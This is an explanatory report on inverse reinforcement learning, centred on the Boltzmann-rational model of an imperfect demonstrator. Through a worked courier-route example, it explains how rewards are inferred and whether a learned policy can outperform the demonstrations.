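# Boltzmann-rational demonstrators in inverse reinforcement learning, and whether the learned policy can outperform them

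## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why is it a problem to assume a perfect demonstrator?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to work out what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with observed behaviour and infers a reward function from it. The observed agent, usually a person, is called the demonstrator, or the "expert" in much of the literature.

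Every IRL method needs a model of how the demonstrator's actions depend on the reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists three common ones. The oldest assumes that the demonstrator is perfect. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better actions are more likely but mistakes are possible. The third, maximum causal entropy, is closely related to the Boltzmann model. A learner that can separate the demonstrator's aims from their mistakes could pursue the aims without repeating the mistakes, and this report is about whether it would then outperform the demonstrator.

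The practical motive for IRL is that people often find it easier to do a task than to specify a reward function for it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane, distance from pedestrians and other factors. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the reward function for driving well. Showing a learner how to drive is simpler than tweaking such a function by hand until the behaviour looks right, as engineers tend to do.

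### States, actions and returns

Suppose a courier rides from a depot to the same customer every morning. From the depot, the courier can take the high street straight to the customer or the canal path to a bridge. At the bridge, the courier can cross or take a muddy detour. The depot, the bridge and the customer's door are the states, and the choices available in each state are the actions. Rewards represent how much the courier likes arriving by a given route.

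| State | Action | Reward now | Next state | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Canal path | 0 | Bridge | 9 |
| Depot | High street | 8 | Customer | 8 |
| Bridge | Cross | 10 | Customer | 10 |
| Bridge | Go round | 6 | Customer | 6 |

A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Here γ = 0.9, so a reward of 10 that arrives one step later is worth 9 today. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The Q-value Q*(s,a) in the last column is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards:

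Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (the average, over the possible next states s', of the highest Q*(s',a'))

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) follows the standard formulation, in which an agent's objective is to maximise expected return. An optimal policy attains the highest possible expected return. The courier's optimal policy is to take the canal path and cross, for a return of 9.

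The real courier is less consistent. They take the canal path on 80% of mornings and, once at the bridge, cross it 90% of the time. So 72% of runs go over the bridge (return 9), 8% go round it (return 0.9 × 6 = 5.4) and 20% use the high street (return 8). The average return is 8.51.

An IRL learner knows the map and sees the choices, but has to infer the reward and Q-value columns. The alternative is behaviour cloning, which skips the reward and trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. Cloning doesn't need to assume that the courier is any good at the job, but it is less useful when circumstances change. If the city closes the high street or builds a second bridge, the frequencies 80% and 90% are of little help, while a reward function still applies.

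Economists make the same distinction. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) liken cloning to statistical summaries of behaviour, and IRL to models that recover preferences. Their example is Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and with little variation. Past behaviour alone could show little about the effects of a lower tax, so economists estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and computed what those buyers would do under other rates.

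### The optimality assumption

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the problem up as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". A reward is an acceptable answer if the demonstrator's policy is optimal under it, and they characterised every reward that passes. Suppose reward depends only on the state, and collect the rewards in a vector R with one entry per state. Label the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in each state is a₁, and let P_a be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under action a. Following the demonstrator forever is then worth (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, again with one entry per state, and the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

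(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry. In words: wherever the demonstrator stands, the states that a₁ leads to must be worth at least as much as the states that a leads to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this in a few lines. The reward for the current state is the same whichever action the agent picks, so it drops out of the comparison and only the value of the next state remains.

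These inequalities are linear in R, so we can search for a solution with linear programming. Too many rewards satisfy them, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. To choose among them, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that put a wide gap between the demonstrator's action and the next best one, and rewards that are small and mostly zero, as Jordan Alexander explains in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

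Later definitions are slightly looser. An encyclopedia entry, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, refers to "(nearly) optimal behavior", and Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, describes the expert as acting "(near) optimally". *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) still uses the strict version, which requires a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. The word "nearly" doesn't specify which departures from the optimum to expect or how often to expect them, and a learner needs both.

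### What a single slip does

Suppose the courier crosses the bridge on 999 mornings and goes round on one. An optimal agent takes an action only if no other action has a higher Q-value, so if the courier is optimal, crossing and going round must have exactly the same Q-value. Under the true reward, the two Q-values differ by 4. An optimal courier with that reward would never go round, so the single detour makes the probability of the data zero under the true reward and rules that reward out.

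If we assume the courier is perfect, a reward function fits the courier's actual habits only if it gives both choices at the bridge the same reward x and gives the high street 0.9x, so that the two choices at the depot also tie. Every policy is optimal under such a reward function. A learner that optimises it may therefore take the canal path and the detour round the bridge every morning, for a true return of 5.4, well below the courier's 8.51. If the detour is already known to have a lower reward than the bridge, no reward function fits the data.

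If we assume a perfect demonstrator, we also lose the information in how often they take each action. Whether they take a detour once in a thousand trips or once in two, we conclude that they are indifferent between the routes, although anyone watching would interpret the two cases very differently. An algorithm can tolerate some violations of the inequalities, but that tolerance is then an unstated model of the demonstrator's mistakes.

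Ties like this are rare in theory, but inconsistent choices are common in practice. Rawat and Rust point out that a typical decision problem has only one best action in each state, so a policy that mixes actions "cannot be optimal in general", yet most policies that researchers estimate from data do mix them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al., 2008) describes its records of real drivers as "inherently noisy and imperfect". According to Alexander in The Gradient, Ng and Russell themselves named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work.

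### Why an optimal demonstrator leaves no room above

The optimality assumption also creates a problem that more data or better algorithms don't remove. Let J_R(π) be the expected return of policy π under reward R, π_D the demonstrator's policy, and R̂ the inferred reward. If the learner chooses R̂ so that π_D is optimal under it, then by definition J_R̂(π_D) ≥ J_R̂(π) for every policy π, so no policy can have a higher expected return than the demonstrator's under the inferred reward.

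J_R̂(π) ≤ J_R̂(π_D) for every policy π.

No policy scores higher than the demonstrator under the inferred reward. The learner can tie, and that is all.

The learned policy might still outperform the demonstrator under the true reward, but only by luck. In the courier's case, the inferred reward R̂ ranks all policies equally, so it gives no basis for choosing the best policy, which earns a true reward of 9, over another that earns 5.4. To improve on the courier other than by luck, the learner needs an inferred reward under which some of the courier's actions were mistakes.

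### Matching the demonstrator

Abbeel and Ng dropped the assumption of a perfect demonstrator and instead assumed one who is "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise a reward. They also gave up on recovering that reward. Their guarantee concerns performance, and it is easy to misread as a promise of improvement over the demonstrator.

They describe each state by k known features, φ(s), such as being in the right lane or having just hit another car. The true reward is a weighted sum of the features, w*·φ(s), with unknown weights. For any policy, let μ(π) be its expected discounted total of each feature. The expected return is then w*·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature totals earn the same return whatever the weights are. If the learner finds a policy π̃ whose totals lie within distance ε of the demonstrator's, and the weights are no longer than 1 as a vector, it follows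 that

|w*·μ(π̃) − w*·μ(π_D)| ≤ ε.

The algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by as wide a margin as possible. It computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats until no weights give the demonstrator a margin above ε. Some random mixture of the policies on the list, with one policy drawn at the start of each run, then matches the demonstrator's feature totals to within ε. Abbeel and Ng prove that this takes a limited number of rounds, and that a number of demonstrations growing roughly in proportion to k is enough.

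They conclude that the resulting policy will perform "comparable to or better than" the expert. The theorem guarantees at least the demonstrator's return minus ε. But the absolute value in the inequality above also limits the matching policy to at most the demonstrator's return plus ε. If the courier problem has three features, one for each way of arriving, a learner that matches the courier on them exactly will copy the detours, going round the bridge on 8% of mornings and earning 8.51.

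Individual policies on the algorithm's list can be better than the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer might inspect the policies (at most k + 1, with a small extension of the method) and pick one. This can get past the ceiling, but it relies on the designer to judge which policy is better.

The experiments fit this reading. In one set, the demonstrator was an optimal policy on a 128-by-128 grid, so no learner could have beaten it. The algorithm approached the demonstrator's performance with far fewer sample runs than three methods that copied actions directly. In the other set, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad. One style was to stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars. The demonstration had a collision score of 0.060 and the learned controller had one of 0.054, which is a good result for a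 test of mimicry. But if the driver had wanted to avoid the other cars and had merely been careless, the feature totals would have looked the same, and a learner that matched them would have kept crashing.

### What "outperform" means

This report examines the stronger claim that if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, and the learner infers the reward on that assumption, the optimal policy for the inferred reward will outperform the demonstrations. The popular version appears in course notes titled *Inverse RL*, which say that cloning can never outperform the expert, whereas IRL can, "given accurate reward modeling". ("Never" is too strong, since a cloner that always takes the courier's most frequent action would earn 9.) *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) makes a related but more careful claim, presenting a method meant to derive the optimal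 policy from demonstrations of mixed and suboptimal quality.

By the usual standard, the learned policy π̂ outperforms the demonstrator if its expected return under the demonstrator's true reward R* is higher than that of the average demonstration, or J_R*(π̂) > J_R*(π_D). A high score under the inferred reward is no evidence of this, because the learner chose its policy to maximise that score. A learner that always takes the canal path and crosses the bridge outperforms the demonstrator, with an expected return of 9 against 8.51.

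A stricter standard is to compare the learner with the best demonstration. By that standard the same learner only ties, because the courier already makes a flawless run on 72% of mornings. Flawless runs become rarer as tasks get longer. Over 50 decisions, each of them right 90% of the time, only about one run in two hundred has no mistakes, so a policy that makes none would probably beat every run in a small collection. When the outcome depends partly on chance, this standard can be unfair, because the best of many runs may have been lucky, and even an optimal policy can have an expected return below it.

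## What does the Boltzmann model say a demonstrator does?

The Boltzmann-rational model is a rule for which mistakes to expect from a demonstrator, and how often. In state s, the demonstrator takes action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s,a')),

where the sum runs over every action a' available in s.

Q*(s,a) is the Q-value, as in the last column of the courier's table. The exponential turns each Q-value into a positive weight, so even a terrible action has some chance of being chosen. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β, which is zero or more, controls how strongly the weights favour better actions. Mathematicians call this function a softmax because it is a softened version of picking the maximum.

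If we divide the probability of one action by that of another, the sum cancels:

π(a|s) / π(b|s) = exp(β(Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b))).

So only the gap between Q-values matters, and adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. For two actions whose Q-values differ by 1, the probabilities are:

| β | Better action | Worse action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
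| 10 | above 0.9999 | below 0.0001 |

The row for β = 3 also describes a gap of 3 at β = 1, because the choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the gap. A value of β therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the units of reward. If we count rewards in cents instead of euros, we have to divide β by 100 to describe the same person.

At β = 1, the model predicts that the courier will wrongly choose the high street on 27% of mornings, where the mistake lowers total reward by 1, and will wrongly go round the bridge on 1.8% of visits to it, where the mistake lowers total reward by 4. The real courier's rates are 20% and 10%. Fitting the depot choices alone gives β ≈ 1.39, and fitting the bridge choices alone gives β ≈ 0.55, so no single β fits both. The courier makes the larger mistake less often, but the model requires a much steeper drop. A learner that assumes the model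 is correct will infer that the detour lowers the courier's reward by less than 4.

### Where the model came from

The formula entered IRL in 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir used it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to treat an expert's actions as evidence about the reward. They claimed that one advantage of their approach was that it didn't assume an infallible expert. They argued that an expert trying to maximize reward is looking for the action with the highest Q*, so a higher Q* should make an action more likely, and this effect should be stronger when we are more confident in the expert. An exponential has these properties and is "easy to reason with", but other increasing functions have them too, so the exact shape of the curve is a convenience. The simulated experts in their experiments didn't follow the formula. One was a reinforcement learner stopped before it reached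 the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

They also wrote the denominator as a constant, Z, and left it out when comparing rewards. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) write it out as the sum over actions. This matters because the sum changes with the reward being considered.

Cognitive scientists arrived at a similar model while studying how people infer someone else's goals. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that observers picture the other person as a planner who chooses actions with probabilities given by a softmax of their expected value, and then reason backwards from the actions to the goal. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched an animated dot move through simple mazes and rated how likely it was to be heading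 for each of three marked goals. The model fit their ratings best with β = 2. In a third experiment, with less erratic paths, the best fit was β = 5, and the model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.97.

This is good evidence about observers but much weaker evidence about demonstrators, because the experimenters designed the dots' paths and nobody measured how people themselves make mistakes. Baker and colleagues allow that our mental models of other people may be simpler than the people. They also suggest that humans may be close to optimal at finding their way through a maze, which would make it a favourable test.

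The model has since become standard. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call it the most prominent behavioural model for agents who discount rewards in the usual exponential way.

### Which mistakes it allows

Under the Boltzmann model, a detour is unlikely rather than impossible, so a single one no longer rules out the courier's true reward. The more reward the courier would lose by taking a detour, the less likely the courier is to take it. By contrast, a demonstrator who chooses at random on, say, one occasion in ten and perfectly otherwise is as likely to blunder when the stakes are high as when they are low. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly exclude an expert who deliberately explores in that way.

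Whenever β is above zero, the model's demonstrator still takes the action with the highest Q-value more often than any other. If a courier takes the wrong turning at some junction on most mornings, that mistake is systematic, and no positive β can produce it under the true reward.

The best action can be the most frequent one and still be rare. If a state has one best action and 99 others that are each worse by 1, a demonstrator with β = 1 picks the best one only 2.7% of the time. The model's predictions also depend on how we list the options. If we split the detour round the bridge into a left-bank route and a right-bank route, equally muddy, the predicted rate of detours at β = 1 rises from 1.8% to 3.5%, although nothing about the courier has changed.

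In the model, slips are also independent. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert's policy stays the same over time and doesn't depend on earlier actions or observations, so the probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. This assumption fails for a courier who is tired all week, or whose choices on Tuesday depend on the mud they met on Monday.

The model's most unrealistic assumption is probably that the demonstrator in effect knows the environment, along with every action's possible consequences and their probabilities, and errs only in the final choice. This is like a chess player working out the exact value of every move and then picking one at random, with better moves more likely to be picked. Using Q* also assumes that the demonstrator discounts the future at a constant rate per step, but Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence from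 the behavioural sciences that people's preferences can reverse as a reward gets closer. The formula doesn't specify why choices vary, which could be due to carelessness or a good reason that the observer can't see.

The demonstrator doesn't account for their own future mistakes. The canal path has a Q* value of 9, which assumes the courier will always cross the bridge. With β = 0.2, the courier would go round it 31% of the time, which lowers the canal path's true value to about 7.9, below the 8 available on the high street. This courier would do better on the high street but still takes the canal path on 55% of mornings.

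### Whole trajectories and soft values

Two other models also use exponentials of reward, and it is easy to confuse them with the softmax over Q*. One is the maximum entropy model that Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It assigns a probability to each complete run, or trajectory, τ, according to its return R(τ):

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all possible runs. The formula has no β because the scale of the rewards does the same job.

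The Boltzmann model is derived from the principle of maximum entropy, not from a theory of how people make mistakes. The derivation starts from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the demonstrator's feature totals. Many distributions over runs satisfy that requirement, and the principle selects the most random of them, which has the model's exponential form. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Gleave and Toyer, justifies this choice with a game in which an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those that fit the data. In that game, the maximum entropy distribution gives the smallest expected prediction error, measured by log loss.

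The formula applies only where the state and action determine the next state, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) and *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) both note. When transitions are random, a natural fix is to multiply exp(R(τ)) by the probability of every transition in the run. Gleave and Toyer show how this goes wrong. An agent can reach a goal by a safe path in two steps, or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to disaster the other half. The goal gives a reward of 1 and disaster gives −100. With a discount factor of γ = 0.1, the safe path is worth 0.1 and the shortcut −49.5 on average. The modified formula gives the safe path a weight of e^0.1 ≈ 1.11, a successful shortcut ½e ≈ 1.36 and a failed one almost 0. It predicts that 55% of runs will take the shortcut and succeed, and that almost none will take it and fail. No agent could behave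 like this, because the shortcut fails half the time.

Ziebart's maximum causal entropy model of 2010 avoids the problem. Its demonstrator, whom we can call soft-optimal, maximises return plus a bonus for acting randomly:

E[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ,aₜ) + (1/β) H(π(·|sₜ)))].

H is the entropy of the choice in each state, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when the choice is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. "Causal" means that the entropy of each choice depends only on what the agent could know at the time. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), this removes the "bonus entropy" from randomness in the environment, so the model no longer favours states where the outcome is unpredictable.

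The policy that maximises this objective is

π(a|s) = exp(β(Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s))), with

Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (the average of V_soft(s') over the possible next states s')

V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ_soft(s,a)).

This is again a softmax, with Q_soft in place of Q*. For a single decision with values Q(a), it is the distribution p(a) that maximises Σ p(a)Q(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log p(a). Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivative with respect to each p(a) must equal the same constant at the maximum, which makes p(a) proportional to exp(βQ(a)). Substituting these probabilities into the objective gives (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(a)), which is V_soft.

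V_soft includes a bonus for randomness in future choices. At the bridge, with β = 1, it equals log(e¹⁰ + e⁶) ≈ 10.02, of which 9.93 is expected reward and 0.09 is the entropy bonus. The soft-optimal courier therefore values the bridge slightly above 10, the highest reward available there. A state with n equally good actions gets a bonus of (log n)/β, so a soft-optimal demonstrator can take a worse action more often than the best one if the worse action leads to a state with enough options.

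### When the models agree

The trajectory model and the soft-optimal model coincide when transitions are deterministic, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also notes. With β = 1 and no discounting, the soft-optimal probability of each step is exp(r(s,a) + V_soft(s') − V_soft(s)). Multiplying these along a run that starts in s₀ cancels every V_soft except the one at the start, which leaves exp(R(τ) − V_soft(s₀)). This is the trajectory formula with Z = exp(V_soft(s₀)). When γ is below 1, Gleave and Toyer get the same form only with a modified likelihood that gives later choices less weight.

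The softmax over Q* agrees with the soft-optimal model at the last decision of a run, because Q* and Q_soft both equal the immediate reward there. It also agrees at earlier decisions if every action leads to the same expected future bonus, because adding the same amount to every Q-value doesn't change the choice probabilities. As β grows, the bonus shrinks towards zero and both models approach optimal behaviour. For a single choice with deterministic outcomes, all three models are the same.

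### β and temperature

The name "Boltzmann" comes from statistical physics, where a high temperature means disorder. Ramachandran and Amir follow that usage, writing α for this report's β and calling 1/α the temperature. Bajgar and colleagues also write α but call it a rationality coefficient. Skalse and Abate, in 2023 and 2025, call β itself a temperature, although it multiplies Q* and a higher value means less randomness. In their 2023 paper, α is the entropy weight in the soft-optimal model and corresponds to 1/β. Gleave and Toyer fix the parameter at 1, so their model represents a more consistent demonstrator as one with larger rewards.

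A demonstrator with "temperature 10" who faces two actions with Q-values 1 apart will take the better one 52% of the time if the convention is to divide Q-values by the temperature, and 99.995% of the time if the convention is to multiply them by it.

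## How is a reward inferred from an imperfect demonstrator?

The Boltzmann formula gives the probability of each action under a given reward. To infer the reward, we use the formula to calculate how probable the demonstrator's actions would be under each candidate reward. We can then work out how plausible every candidate is, which is the Bayesian approach, or look for the single reward that makes the actions most probable.

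### The Bayesian procedure

Ramachandran and Amir start from a prior, p(R), which gives the probability of each reward function R before anyone has seen the demonstrator act. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of R after seeing a record D of states and actions:

p(R|D) ∝ p(R) × Π π_R(a|s).

The product runs over every choice in the record, and π_R is the Boltzmann policy under R. Chance events, such as where an action leads, also affect the record's probability, but they contribute the same factor whatever the reward, so it cancels.

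There are usually far too many reward functions to check them all, so the original algorithm takes a random walk among them, a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo:

1. Propose a new reward by slightly changing the current one.
2. Solve the decision problem under the proposed reward to get Q*.
3. Use the Boltzmann formula to get the probability of each observed action, and multiply these together. The result is the likelihood.
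4. Multiply the likelihood by the prior.
5. If the result is higher than for the current reward, move to the new reward. If it is only 30% as high, move with probability 0.3 and otherwise stay.
6. Repeat, often thousands of times.

In the long run, the walk spends time at each reward in proportion to its posterior probability.

Suppose a demonstrator visits a state 20 times, taking action A 15 times and action B 5 times. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that β = 1 and that the gap between the two actions' Q-values has only four possible values, all equally likely beforehand.

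| Q(A) − Q(B) | Predicted share of A | Likelihood (millionths) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.95 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 12.8 | 73.8% |
| 2 | 88% | 3.6 | 20.7% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.001 | 0.01% |

Even if the prior favoured a gap of 2 over a gap of 1 by three to one, the posterior would still slightly favour 1. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, the likelihood would favour 1 over 2 by about 340,000 to one, and the choice of prior would hardly matter.

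The learner still has to choose one policy using the posterior over rewards. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average return over the posterior equals its return under the average reward. The learner can therefore average the rewards sampled from the posterior and find the optimal policy for that average.

### Maximum likelihood

The second approach looks for the reward parameters θ that maximise the logarithm of the likelihood, which *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives as

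L(θ) = Σ [βQ*(s,a) − log Σ exp(βQ*(s,a'))].

This is the Bayesian procedure with a flat prior, keeping only the peak of the posterior. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes how to climb to a peak by gradient ascent, changing θ a little at a time in the direction that raises L fastest. That direction is

∇L = β Σ [∇Q*(s,a) − Σ π(a'|s) ∇Q*(s,a')].

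The first term raises the Q-value of the action the demonstrator took. The second lowers the Q-value of every action in proportion to how often the model already expects it. In the 20-visit example, the slope with respect to the gap is β(15 − 20p), where p is the predicted probability of A. If we start with no gap, p is 0.5 and the slope is positive, so the gap grows. It stops growing when p = 0.75, which means

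β(Q(A) − Q(B)) = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

The data determine the product of β and the reward gap, but not either value separately. A product of 1.1 could come from a careful demonstrator facing a trivial choice (β = 10, gap = 0.11) or a careless one facing an important choice (β = 0.1, gap = 11).

When actions have later consequences, we also need to know how Q* responds to a change in the reward. Q* contains a maximum over the next actions, so it has kinks where two actions tie, and ordinary differentiation fails there. The soft-optimal model has no kinks. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) derives its gradient one step at a time:

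∇Q_soft(s,a) = ∇r(s,a) + γ × (the average of ∇Q_soft(s',a') over next states and the model's next actions).

If we raise the reward for some action by a small amount, Q_soft rises by that amount times the discounted number of times the modelled demonstrator will go on to take the action.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, maximising this likelihood is equivalent to fitting the maximum causal entropy model. The likelihood is highest when the model's expected feature totals match the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng also aimed to match these totals, but here the matching policy is the learner's model of a noisy demonstrator, and the learner can follow a different policy.

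Gradient ascent may also stop at a peak that isn't the highest. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that this can be a problem for a soft-optimal demonstrator when transitions are random. The paper compares maximum likelihood with a "min-max" method, which picks the reward that minimizes the gap between the demonstrator's score and the best achievable score, where both scores include an entropy bonus. The two methods are equivalent when transitions are deterministic or data are unlimited. With random transitions and limited data, only the min-max problem is guaranteed to be convex, which means that any minimum the search finds is the lowest.

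### What behaviour cannot reveal

Even unlimited data from one environment leave some features of the reward undetermined. The first is its scale, as in the 15-of-20 example. Learners therefore often set β to a convenient value. A wrong value matters mainly when something else, such as a prior or a second demonstrator, depends on the scale.

The second is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s', where Φ is any function of the state. For the courier, Φ could be 10 at the bridge and 0 elsewhere.

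| State | Action | True reward | Shaped reward | True Q-value | Shaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Canal path | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Depot | High street | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Bridge | Cross | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Bridge | Go round | 6 | −4 | 6 | −4 |

Under the true reward, the courier likes arriving by the bridge, while under the shaped reward they like the canal path itself and get nothing from crossing. But the gaps between Q-values are 1 at the depot and 4 at the bridge under both rewards, so a Boltzmann-rational courier would behave identically.

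If β is known, essentially no ambiguity about the reward remains. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and "S'-redistribution", which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same result for soft-optimal demonstrators.

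*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains the size of the ambiguity by counting. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, which matches the number of values of Φ, one for each state.

A perfect demonstrator would reveal much less about the reward. If the courier always took the canal path, we would know that it was better than the high street but not by how much. We can infer the size of the gap from how often the courier makes mistakes, provided that the Boltzmann model correctly describes how the two are related.

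The data can't confirm that the learner's model of the demonstrator is correct. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), a soft-optimal model can explain any policy that gives every action some probability, if the reward is unrestricted. The same is true of the Boltzmann model, because we can choose Q-values that reproduce those probabilities and then work out the rewards. The real courier goes round the bridge on 10% of visits, so a learner that assumes β = 1 infers a gap of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 between the Q-values of the two options there. This fits the courier's behaviour perfectly, even though the true gap is 4.

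### Why the ambiguity is harmless in an unchanged environment

The shaping terms cancel in pairs along any run. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) is left (if Φ is zero where the run ends). Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy that starts in s₀ by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the ranking either.

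To find a good policy for the same environment, a learner can use any reward that differs from the true one only by scale and shaping. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out a simple choice for a soft-optimal demonstrator with β = 1: r(s,a) = log π(a|s), the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities.

A soft-optimal courier with β = 1 would have log-probabilities of −0.31 for the canal path, −1.33 for the high street, −0.02 for crossing and −4.02 for going round. If we treat these as rewards and discount as usual, the three routes have the following returns:

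| Route | True return | Return using log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Canal path, then cross | 9 | −0.33 |
| High street | 8 | −1.33 |
| Canal path, then go round | 5.4 | −3.93 |

Each return is lower by 9.33, so the best route is still the canal path and the bridge. If the discount factor or the layout of the streets changed, the log-probabilities could rank the routes wrongly.

### Using a second environment

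Observing the same preferences in different circumstances can remove the shaping ambiguity. Suppose a second courier has the same rewards as the first but is much less patient, with γ = 0.5. Under the true reward, the canal path is worth only 5 to this courier, against 8 for the high street, so with β = 1 the courier takes the canal path on 5% of mornings. Under the shaped reward in the table above, the canal path would still be worth 9, and the courier would take it on 73% of mornings.

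We can also solve for the rewards directly. Let c be the reward for crossing and d the canal path's immediate reward minus the high street's. The first courier's choices at the depot give d + 0.9c = 1, and the second's give d + 0.5c = −3. Subtracting gives 0.4c = 4, so c = 10 and d = −8, as in the original table. We still can't determine a constant added to both depot rewards, but it affects no decision because every run starts at the depot.

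Cao and colleagues prove the general result for soft-optimal demonstrators with a known entropy weight. If two agents share a reward but have different discount factors, or act in environments with different transitions, their policies determine the reward up to a constant, as long as the two problems differ enough. They differ enough exactly when, for any two functions of the state that would shift the rewards in the two problems by the same amount for every state and action, at least one of the functions is constant.

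In practice, a small difference between the discount factors may not help much. The courier's c is the difference between the two depot gaps divided by the difference between the discount factors. With factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.1 in one gap changes c by 0.25. With factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the same error changes c by 10. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that estimated policies always contain some error, so the equations must not magnify it.

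A deadline can sometimes take the place of a second environment. Cao and colleagues show that one environment can be enough to infer the reward if the reward doesn't change over time, the value of the final state is known, and the actions are sufficiently varied. A demonstrator close to the deadline has less future to consider, so their choices depend more on immediate rewards.

### Avoiding repeated planning

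Step 2 of the Bayesian procedure takes the most computation. Each proposed reward requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, and the random walk may need thousands of proposals. Economists had the same difficulty with dynamic discrete choice models. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that these models are equivalent to the soft-optimal model under standard assumptions.

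ValueWalk, the 2024 method of Bajgar and colleagues, reverses the order. It proposes Q-values and computes the reward from them:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ × (the average, over the possible next states s', of the highest Q(s',a')).

If the proposed Q-values are 9 for the canal path and 10 for crossing, the canal path's reward must be 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. This takes one multiplication and one subtraction, while computing Q-values from rewards requires working back from every possible future. The algorithm uses the proposed Q-values to compute the likelihood and the resulting rewards to compute the prior, then continues the walk as before. The reward calculation is also easy to differentiate, so the algorithm can use gradients to make better proposals.

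Bajgar and colleagues timed ValueWalk on small grids against Ramachandran and Amir's original PolicyWalk and a version of it with gradient-based proposals. They measured seconds per effective sample, which accounts for the similarity between neighbouring points on a random walk.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
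| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, gradients alone made PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and ValueWalk was 24 times faster than this gradient-based version. ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. It took 2 to 19 hours to train on three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, while AVRIL, an earlier approximate method, took one to five minutes.

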